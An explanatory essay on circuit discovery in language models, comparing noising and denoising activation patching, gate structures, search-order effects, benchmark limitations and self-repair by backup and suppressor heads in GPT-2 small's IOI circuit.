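In the simplest case, two components feed a third, and only the third affects the output directly. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an AND gate, where the third component is active only if both inputs are present, and an OR gate, where either input is enough. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add the ADDER gate, which sums its inputs, and build all three gates in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads.

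Each head writes a constant 1 (1.5 for the second head of the ADDER), or 0 when corrupted. If x is the sum of what the two heads write, the output is ReLU(x − 1) for AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for OR and ReLU(x) for ADDER. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Gate | Output with both heads clean | With one clean | With neither clean | Noising effect of each head | Denoising effect of each head |
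|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and 1.5 |

Noising either input of the AND gate breaks it, so noising exposes both inputs. Denoising one input does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. In the OR gate, noising one input does nothing because the other is still clean, while denoising either one fully restores the output. Both methods expose both inputs of the ADDER gate. The interaction effect, as the previous section defined it, is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 for AND, 1 − (0 + 0) = +1 for OR and 0 for ADDER.

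In the five-layer example, layers C and D can substitute for each other, so ablating either one alone does not reduce performance. If we start with all five layers ablated and restore one at a time, performance rises by 0 for A, by 3 for each of B, C and D, and by 1 for E. Testing every layer by both ablating and restoring it doubles the number of runs, but the search would then have kept C and D. Layer A would still score 0 because its two heads cancel each other out in both tests.

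In some arrangements, noising and denoising both miss a component that matters. Suppose the output requires head R and at least one of heads P and Q, which can be written as (P OR Q) AND R. Noising P alone doesn't change the output because Q is still clean, and denoising P alone doesn't change it because R is still corrupted. P therefore scores 0 both ways, and so does Q. Chen and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover this case, since they assume that every gate feeds the output directly.

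### What a greedy search keeps

With noising, which inputs of an OR gate a search keeps depends on whether it restores each component after testing it. The layer-first search restores them, so it tests each input with the other intact and discards both. ACDC permanently removes the first input it tests, which makes the second indispensable. The order of testing therefore determines which input it keeps, as it did when we removed heads one at a time in the five-layer example.

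With denoising, the same thing happens to an AND gate. Restoring the first input has no effect, so the search marks it as irrelevant but leaves it restored. Restoring the second input then activates the gate, so the search marks only the second as important.

Conmy and colleagues confirmed the OR case on their own toy model, where ACDC kept one input and a gradient-based method kept neither. They say easy fixes exist but would rather see work on real language models, where it is less clear which improvements matter. One fix is to repeat the search in different orders, but an OR gate with five inputs would need at least five orders, because each run keeps only the input it visits last.

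The order in which ACDC visits components also affects which ones it keeps. It visits later layers first, so if two redundant heads in different layers feed the same component, it drops the later one and keeps the earlier one. Within a layer, it visits heads in order of their number. This numbering is arbitrary, yet Conmy and colleagues got better results on one task when they visited heads in ascending order.

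### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues sort search methods into three families. Besides greedy search and gradient estimates, they consider learned masks, which attach an adjustable weight to every edge and train the weights to keep the circuit faithful with few edges. With noising, the families recover the following:

| Method family | Example | AND inputs | OR inputs | ADDER inputs |
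|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | ACDC | all | one | all |
| Gradient estimate | attribution patching on edges | all | none | all |
| Learned mask | Edge Pruning | all | one | all |

With denoising, the AND and OR columns swap. The gradient estimate misses OR gates entirely because it scores each edge with all the others intact, when a small change to one input doesn't affect the gate's output. A learned mask keeps only one OR input because a second would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful. Which input it keeps depends on the starting weights.

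So the smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER input but only one input from each OR gate. Chen and colleagues also measure completeness by removing the circuit from the model and seeing how much damage this does, which is a simpler test than the one Wang and colleagues used for IOI. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every OR and ADDER input but only one input from each AND gate.

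They address this by searching in both directions at once. For a fixed number of edges, they minimise the distance between the circuit's output and the full model's in the clean run plus the same distance in the corrupted run. In ACDC, they add the two changes that an edge causes and compare the total with the threshold. They also label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do.

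They tested this on GPT-2 small with IOI, year-range completion and a reflexive-pronoun task ("Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves"). Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing noising circuits of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds. To measure this, they extracted 30 circuits per method, each with a different seed, and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. With 1,000-edge circuits on IOI, combining the directions reduced the average disagreement by about 22 edges for ACDC, 5 for the gradient estimate and 90 for Edge Pruning. They tabulate the reduction but not the disagreement itself, so it is hard to tell how much variation was left.

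Faithfulness barely changed, except with the gradient estimate, where noising alone did clearly worse. Chen and colleagues admit that this makes it difficult to show that their circuits are better than existing ones, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical. Their analysis predicts this result, because a second OR input adds nothing to faithfulness. Anyone who judges circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore see little reason to run the second direction.

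In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored sets of heads instead of single heads. Noising alone did at least as well as two ways of combining it with denoising on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A likely reason is that a set can contain both inputs of an OR gate, and noising them together reveals the gate. But the comparison somewhat favours noising, because two of the three measures give a circuit a higher score when removing it does more damage, which is also what training on a noising score optimises.

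The gate labels seem to reflect real structure in the IOI circuit. Chen and colleagues found that AND gates usually join heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needs input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. OR gates almost always join heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. But the labels depend on the search method too. ACDC produced nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, whereas Edge Pruning produced mostly ADDER edges.

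### Four runs, two scores

A general account has to allow for partial dependence, because most components are not on-off switches. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, gives such an account using terms from causal mediation analysis, the part of statistics that estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step.

Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M a component. Write M(a) for M's output on the clean prompt and Y for the metric, such as the logit difference. The account needs four forward passes:

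- Y(a), the clean run;
- Y(a′), the corrupted run;
- Y(a, M(a′)), the clean run with M corrupted (noising);
- Y(a′, M(a)), the corrupted run with M restored (denoising).

Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The difference between them is the interaction term (INT):

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

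It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. The names are not standard, and some authors use "natural indirect effect" for what denoising measures.

PIE is the effect of M when everything around M is corrupted. INT is how much that effect grows when everything around M is clean, and NIE is the sum of the two. For an input to the AND gate, PIE is 0 and INT is +1, so NIE is 1. For an input to the OR gate, PIE is 1 and INT is −1, so NIE is 0. The signs of INT are the reverse of those for the pairwise interaction effect, which compares a joint loss with two separate losses.

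The total effect of changing the prompt, Y(a) − Y(a′), is the sum of PIE, INT and the effect of restoring everything except M. Noising includes all of INT in M's score, although INT is due just as much to the components that M interacts with. In the AND gate, noising includes INT in the scores of both inputs, so the scores add up to 2 while the total effect is 1.

### Why the interaction term is hard to avoid

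Suppose a head adds a vector h to the residual stream, and r is the rest of the stream at that point, from the earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. The later layers receive only the sum, r + h. Patching the head replaces h with h′ but leaves r unchanged. In the four runs, the later layers therefore receive r + h, r′ + h′, r + h′ and r′ + h.

If the later layers respond in a straight line, the effect of changing h is the same whatever r is, and INT is 0. If the response is curved, the effect depends on r. Take a case where r and h are single numbers and the later layers simply square their sum. Then:

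INT = (r + h)² − (r + h′)² − (r′ + h)² + (r′ + h′)² = 2 × (r − r′) × (h − h′)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version, in which the size of INT is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves the rest of the stream, and the greatest curvature of the later layers between the four points. Every transformer component has such a bypass, and attention weights, normalisation steps and MLPs all introduce curvature. INT is small only if the two prompts produce similar activations or the response is nearly linear between them. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched output of six IOI heads from its clean value to its corrupted value, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

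However, a zero INT doesn't prove that a component acts alone. In the (P OR Q) AND R arrangement, P has an INT of 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. Head 11.2 in GPT-2 small, a backup name mover, looks similar. Its INT is only +0.002, but its noising effect changes from −0.36 to +0.24 once the name movers are gone.

### How much the rankings disagree

A search that keeps the highest-scoring heads depends on their ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of several models by NIE and by PIE, and compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

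| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Completing a year range | the start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | three new names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | three new names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
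| Completing a year range | the start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the most informative comparison, because only the corrupted prompt differs. The lowest correlations may partly reflect the many heads that score near zero both ways, since tiny differences can change their order. But the disagreement is also large among the heads that matter. These are some of the scores for the IOI circuit with three new names in the corrupted prompt, with all 144 heads ranked from most helpful to most harmful.

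| Head | Class | Denoising (PIE) | Rank | Noising (NIE) | Rank | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.575 | 1 | +0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | name mover | +1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | +1.214 | 1 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | induction | +0.020 | 19 | +1.082 | 2 | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | 63 | +0.544 | 5 | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | previous-token | +0.001 | 62 | +0.451 | 7 | +0.451 |
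| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 scores almost nine times as high under denoising as under noising. Head 9.6 is the second most helpful head under denoising but the third most harmful under noising. A noising search that ranks heads by signed score would discard head 9.6, while one that ranks by absolute score would probably keep it.

Denoising misses more of the heads that detect the repeated name than noising does. If we keep the top 26 heads, the size of the published circuit, noising includes all nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads, while denoising includes only 5.5. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name for a restored repeat signal to act on. Even if the signal reached the last token, the name movers could copy only the new names, so neither "Mary" nor "John" would gain much. A restored name mover doesn't have this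 problem, because its clean output already carries "Mary".

These are also averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across pairs is larger than the size of its mean.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the sign of INT doesn't identify the gate type. Induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT, but they interact with the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways. An induction head matters less once an S-inhibition head is ablated, as in an AND gate, because the S-inhibition head no longer uses its output. The pairwise interaction is therefore negative, as it is for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, previous-token or induction head. The eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover all have positive interactions. For example, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the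 harm done by negative name mover 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62. Neither an AND gate nor an OR gate describes a component that does harm to an extent that depends on how much another component helps.

A single component can also play both roles. On the year task in GPT-2 small, ablating the second MLP block, MLP1, causes a loss of 0.374 and ablating the third, MLP2, causes a loss of 0.517, but ablating both causes a loss of 1.107. The interaction of +0.216 suggests that they partly do the same job. Yet MLP2 has an interaction of −0.391 with MLP0, the first block, whose output it relies on. MLP2 therefore behaves like an OR input with MLP1 and like part of an AND-like chain with MLP0.

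### The choice of corrupted prompt

Patching detects only components whose outputs differ between the two prompts, as in the Colosseum example. For IOI, Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change the prompt. Changing which name repeats shows where the model represents the indirect object, and removing the repetition shows which heads detect it. Changing all the names is the way to find every relevant component.

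In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted IOI prompts by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", then restored one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Using logit difference as the metric, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers. They failed to detect the other two, heads 9.6 and 10.0, with any metric they tried. When they instead kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, they could detect the name movers.

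When the two prompts are similar, INT is small and noising and denoising agree, but the search can still miss part of the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names, so both prompts contained a repeated name, and a head that only signals repetition gave much the same output in both. The noising and denoising rankings nearly matched, yet noising left all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26. It had ranked one of them, head 5.5, second when they used three new names instead.

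Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes to the prompt when exploring and large ones when confirming a finished circuit. This is sensible when exploration only generates ideas, but in a coarse-to-fine search it also discards layers, so a head that a small change can't reveal may be discarded with its layer before the researcher tries a larger one. Running the layer step with at least two different corrupted prompts would reduce this risk.

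A component's measured importance also depends on the wording of the prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts written in different templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Random error in the scores would not produce such a clean split. Averaging over mixed templates can therefore push a component that matters in only some of them below the threshold. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways.

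*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that a circuit depends on the whole estimation procedure, including the sampled inputs and the selection rule, as well as on the model. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found a weaker dependence when it compared four ways of corrupting the input to ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, on the task of detecting repeated segments. It concluded that the choice of corruption affected the size of the circuit more than it affected the underlying mechanism. Different corruptions may give more similar results when they all disrupt the same thing.

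### Why compiled test models flatter search methods

To check whether a search finds the right components, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a compiler, can produce one by turning a short program into transformer weights. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr models, one that computes the proportion of a given symbol in a list and one that reverses a list. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly, even though it drops one input of a simple OR gate.

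Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain why such tests are easy. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own separate directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Changing one variable therefore affects only the operations that use it. The effects add up unless one of those operations combines the variable with something else that the corruption has changed, for example by comparing two counts. They measured INT in all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of a popular benchmark. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

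For most of these programs, then, noising and denoising give the same score, and a high success rate is weak evidence of how well a search would do on a model like GPT-2 small. The choice of corruption still mattered for these programs. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the corrupted inputs, because otherwise ACDC recovered none of the components that depend only on position.

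*InterpBench* (2024) aims to be a more realistic benchmark by training 85 new transformers to follow the same circuits instead of using the compiled weights directly. These models have up to four heads per layer so that some heads can lie outside the circuit. The benchmark also includes a small model trained on a simplified IOI circuit. But as in the compiled models, components outside the circuit have much smaller effects than those inside it, so the circuit is easy to find by testing one component at a time. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, head 9.6 belongs to the IOI circuit but ranks 142nd of 144 heads by noising.

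## What happens when another component can take over?

When a researcher ablates one component, others can change their contributions and restore part of the behaviour. Researchers call this self-repair, and it helps explain why noising ranks head 9.6 near the bottom despite its central role. Self-repair lowers the measured importance of the components that normally produce the behaviour, and the inactive components that can replace them may also score close to zero.

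### How the IOI backups came to light

Most heads in the IOI circuit have counterparts with the same function, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. With the name movers ablated, they repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits and labelled the eight strongest backup name movers.

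Only four of the eight backups behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours networks that still work with parts missing.

Gong and colleagues compared separate and joint losses on a single IOI template, where the intact logit difference is 2.57. They replaced outputs with zeros:

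| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating the name movers as a group would give a loss of 0.28, close to the sum of their separate losses, with no sign of an interaction. The same goes for the backups. Only ablating the two groups together reveals the other 0.72.

### Self-repair outside the IOI task

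Later studies found self-repair in larger models and traced some of it to a different cause. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated entire layers of Chinchilla 7B on factual statements and named the resulting compensation the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda recount in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that part of the mechanism was erasure, in which late MLP blocks partly cancel what earlier components have written, and cancel less when that output is removed. The finding bears directly on coarse-to-fine search, whose first step also ablates whole layers.

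McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in an attention head, the negative name mover 10.7. It lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict, a behavior they called copy suppression. With the name movers gone, the head has much less to suppress. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating head 10.7 alone raises the logit difference by 1.25, but ablating it after the name movers lowers the difference by 0.27.

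Suppression hides the importance of a name mover just as a backup does, but it is easier to detect. Suppose a name mover adds 4 to the model's score and a suppressor always cancels half of that, leaving 2. Ablating the name mover lowers the score by 2 instead of 4, and ablating the suppressor raises it by 2. Ablating both lowers it by 2, so the interaction is 2 − (2 − 2) = +2, the same sign as for a redundant pair. But a search that keeps effects of either sign would find both heads, because each has a large effect of its own, which a dormant backup does not.

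Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect as what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later components. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They ablated each head by replacing its output with one from unrelated text, on up to a million tokens per model. They found self-repair in several model families and sizes, mostly in the later layers. For the same head, it ranged from almost nothing to more than the direct effect, depending on the token. They concluded that a single clear mechanism was unlikely.

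Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from another head or neuron. Before the final matrix computes the logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. A head's output often points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shrinks the stream, and dividing by a smaller factor enlarges everything that remains. If the correct logit is 15, a 2% decrease in this factor adds about 0.3, which can offset much of what a head contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. How often the factor shrinks depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of the selected tokens when the head's output was replaced with one from other text, 99% when it was replaced with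 an average, and 100% when it was replaced with zero.

Some of the remaining repair came from individual neurons in the last MLP block that had been erasing the head's output. In Llama-7B, the strongest such neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens, so a search that averages over varied text would probably give each neuron a low score.

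Rushing and Nanda also tentatively explain why models have replacements. Each layer may improve a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads can then do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. When Rushing and Nanda fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups moved names too. They also saw backups moving names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. But previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have replacements, which suggests that the explanation covers only some kinds of work.

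### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned the discovery of the IOI backups into a general procedure, conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and ablates every other head twice, once with S intact and once with S removed. The score of a head u is the growth in its effect:

score(u) = effect(u, S removed) − effect(u, S intact)

The effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the clean run and averaged over prompts. Researchers can compute it without knowing the right answer. For the 141 heads that remain in GPT-2 small, the procedure takes 283 runs per prompt besides the clean one. In the five-layer example, supplying layer D as the primary set would expose layer C, whose loss rises from 0 to 3.

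The change in u's effect on the logits equals the sum of all interactions between u and one or more members of S. This sum includes interactions among three or more heads, so the researcher doesn't have to compute them one by one.

The proof that scores from the intact model can fail rests on a small construction. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent. Let b be the backup's activation, which is 1 normally and 0 under ablation. The model's output depends on the term

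q + (1 − q) × b

When q = 1, the term is 1 for any b, so ablating the backup doesn't change it and the gradient with respect to b is 0. The same is true of an irrelevant head that also has an activation of 1 but isn't in the formula. When q = 0, the term equals b, so ablating the backup reduces it from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

In the IOI test, Gong and colleagues supplied the three name movers and measured how well each score ranked the eight backups above the other 133 heads. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing gives 0.5.

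| Score | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based attribution | intact | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | both, compared | 0.941 |

Two other rankings do better than 0.665 without ablation. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers gives 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to "Mary" from the last token gives 0.96. The real backups are therefore not perfectly dormant, unlike the one in the proof. But both rankings require the researcher to already know the name movers, or at least what they do. They also benefit from all eight backups being in the last three layers. When only the heads in those layers are compared, the two rankings fall to about 0.78 and 0.79, while conditional co-ablation stays at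 0.91.

A high ROC-AUC doesn't guarantee a clean list, either. The top eight heads include four of the backups and the top twenty include six.

Gong and colleagues also checked that the result depends on removing the right heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they did, how far they shifted the output, and depth. With these as primary sets, the average score fell to 0.40, which is below chance. The method still works with an incomplete primary set, scoring 0.94 with a single name mover, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowers the score to 0.74.

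A greedy search that has found one name mover can therefore go on to find its backups. A search that has found nothing has no primary set to start from, and Gong and colleagues treat finding one as a separate problem. Trying every head in turn as the primary set means testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, and it would still miss a job that any one of three heads can do alone.

To test whether the new heads complete the circuit, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and compared how much each lost. The difference was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups, 0.24 with the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation added, and 0.50 with eight random heads added instead. For the documented circuit, which includes the backups, the difference was 0.30.

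The drop to 0.24 is weaker evidence than it looks. Choosing heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed reduced the difference further, to 0.18, even though only one of those eight heads was a documented backup. The test also covers only one removal, whereas Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion covers every subset of the circuit.

The evidence for conditional co-ablation is weaker outside IOI. In twelve tests on four mechanisms in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between its score and the amount of repair each head carried out was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues ablated the top four induction heads along with ten more heads. Averaged over model families, choosing those ten by conditional co-ablation did 6.7 times as much damage as choosing them at random. But choosing them by a gradient-based score from the intact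 model did 6.9 times as much, so comparing the intact and ablated states brought no clear advantage there.

### Does ablation recruit a backup or release an opposition?

Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that become active when the primary ones fail. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensating components already counteract the behaviour in the intact model, and that ablation only reduces this opposition.

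They asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a nearly identical one of the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carry a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core, they varied its activation in steps. Let a be the core's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner statement and m the midpoint of the two. Replacing the activation with any value v then corresponds to a dose:

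λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The clean activation is a dose of +1, the partner's activation is −1, and the midpoint between them is 0. Every ordinary ablation falls somewhere on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose where. If the core has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, replacing it with the average of 4 is a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero is a dose of −4, far outside the range between the two statements' activations.

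At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. Between −1 and +1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line (an affine law):

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes at dose 0, and the slope γ is its coupling to the core. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has a slope of −0.73 and, on true statements, an "own" term of −0.33. It therefore lowers the score for the right verdict by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 at dose 0, but raises the score by 0.40 at dose −1. A researcher who saw only the first and last of these effects might conclude that the neuron had begun to compensate.

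Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, of which 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. If a component switched on only when the core failed, its response would stay flat up to some threshold and then rise. They found no such step, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well. Slightly curved fits predicted them better, so the results support a smooth, graded response more than a strictly linear one. The proportion of negative slopes may not be typical of other components, because they picked components whose output visibly promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsity.

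They then applied the method to IOI, using two versions of each sentence with the names exchanged. They swapped the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 between the versions and measured ten heads in the two layers above. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a more conventional test, ablating all three name movers together and measuring how much this changed the loss from ablating each backup. The table shows their results beside the slopes from Ahmad and colleagues.

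| Head | Resembles a name mover? | Loss, name movers intact | Change once they are gone | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | yes | +0.113 | −0.015 | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | yes | +0.110 | +0.017 | about 0 |
| 9.0 | yes | −0.024 | +0.009 | not testable |
| 10.6 | yes | +0.177 | +0.097 | about 0 |
| 9.7 | no | +0.336 | +0.028 | not testable |
| 11.9 | no | +0.045 | +0.066 | −0.018 |
| 10.2 | no | +0.052 | +0.260 | −0.084 |
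| 11.2 | no | −0.359 | +0.596 | −0.127 |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | no | −1.249 | +1.52 | −0.886 |

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the swapped name movers, so the swap cannot affect them.

Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers barely respond when the name movers are removed. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 respond most strongly of all the backups, though they behave differently from name movers. The methods used in both studies rank these two highest and find little or no response in 10.10 and 10.1.

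They also agree that suppression matters a lot. The changes for the eight backups add up to 1.06, less than the 1.52 for head 10.7 alone. The direct contributions that Gong and colleagues recorded also support this. When they removed the name movers, which had contributed 2.52, the total rose by 1.11 for the eight backups and by 1.17 for all the other heads. Slightly more than half of the compensation therefore came from heads that nobody had labelled as backups. Conditional co-ablation compares only the size of each effect, so it gives a negative score to a head whose harm shrinks and cannot find head 10.7's share.

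Suppressors can also take over for each other. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, showed no reliable slope at first. When Ahmad and colleagues swapped head 10.7 along with the name movers, the slope for 11.10 nearly quadrupled and its response became close to linear.

Components can also react to an ablation in ways that make the damage worse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit lowers the model's score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, because without the circuit those heads push the model towards the wrong name.

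Some of the disagreement about recruitment and release is a matter of wording. Under the affine law, a component can have an "own" term of 0.1 and a slope of −0.1. Such a component contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.1 at dose 0, which is what Gong and colleagues would call a dormant backup. Their data also show a graded response. When they scaled down the name movers in steps of a quarter, the average loss from ablating a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

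It is still disputed whether the compensating heads do harm in the intact model. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 clearly do, so "opposition" describes them well. Head 10.2 helps a little in the intact model and more once the name movers are removed, so "backup" seems the better word for it.

### How far do the methods explain the conflict?

The four IOI studies differ in what they removed, what they put in its place and what they measured.

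| Study | Name movers removed | Replacement | Measure for each later head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | all three | average over sentences with three other names | direct effect on the logits afterwards |
| Gong and colleagues | all three | zeros | growth in its effect on all logits |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | all three | output from one sentence with three other names | change in its effect on the logit difference |
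| Ahmad and colleagues | 9.6 and 9.9 | output from the sentence with the names exchanged | slope of its contribution |

The replacement value is probably not the main reason for the conflict. When Gong and colleagues repeated their test with averages, activations from other prompts, and random values, the ROC-AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 also responded weakly to two quite different replacements.

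The number of name movers removed may matter for some heads. Ahmad and colleagues left name mover 10.0 in place, and it partly compensated for the other two. This could explain why head 10.6 has no reliable slope in their test but responds when all three name movers are removed.

I think the choice of measure explains more. Wang and colleagues picked the heads with the largest direct effects after the ablation, not those whose effects had grown the most, so a head with a moderate effect both before and after would qualify. Head 10.10 looks like an example, since ablating it lowers the score by 0.11 with the name movers present and 0.10 without them. Some of the "backups" may simply be weaker name movers, which would fit Rushing and Nanda's observation that these heads move names in ordinary text. The direct effect also excludes the responses of later heads, which the total effect includes.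 Measuring both effects for every head, before and after removal and on the same prompts, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

Differences in method could also plausibly explain why estimates of LayerNorm's role conflict. Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial part of self-repair to it, but Ahmad and colleagues put its share at 4.5% at most. Swapping activations between two nearly identical prompts should change the size of the residual stream much less than inserting zeros or activations from unrelated text. In IOI, Gong and colleagues held the LayerNorm factors fixed and found that the backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling cannot be the whole explanation there.

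### Can a search rely on repair being partial?

Rushing and Nanda argue that repair is not too worrying for a circuit search, which needs only to separate important components from unimportant ones, not to measure each effect exactly. On ordinary text, repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter far more than the rest. Suppose one component is worth 3 and all the others are worth less than 0.1 each. If repair hides two-thirds of the first component's effect, it still scores 1, well above the others.

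This works less well on the narrow sets of prompts that most circuit studies use, because repair can be almost complete or even excessive on them. In IOI, ablating all three name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5%, and ablating head 9.6 alone increases it. Rushing and Nanda also found an exception on ordinary text, a head in Pythia-410M whose large direct effects on many tokens had no clear relation to the loss from ablating it.

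Other components may also compensate for one head but not for another of similar importance, so a threshold can separate the two heads for reasons unrelated to what they do. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this problem for borderline components.

Their argument also covers only components that already contribute to the behaviour. A dormant backup has almost no effect even before repair, so a search that relies on the gap between strong and weak components can miss it. The search can therefore find every component that currently produces a behaviour and still poorly predict the effect of removing them. An engineer who disabled the three name movers to stop GPT-2 small from naming the indirect object would leave about 95% of the logit difference in place.

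## Can the coarse first step discard something that matters?

A dormant backup scores near zero because another component already does its job. A group of components can also score near zero when some members help the behaviour and others work against it, like the two heads in layer A of the five-layer example. Only a coarse-to-fine search misses components because of this cancellation, since it discards the layer before testing the heads inside it.

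### When removing more does less harm

The clearest measurement of opposing groups comes from the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated three sets of heads on 1,000 prompt pairs by replacing each head's output at every position with its output on a prompt containing three new names.

| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| the 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
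| the 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| all 144 | 3.68 |

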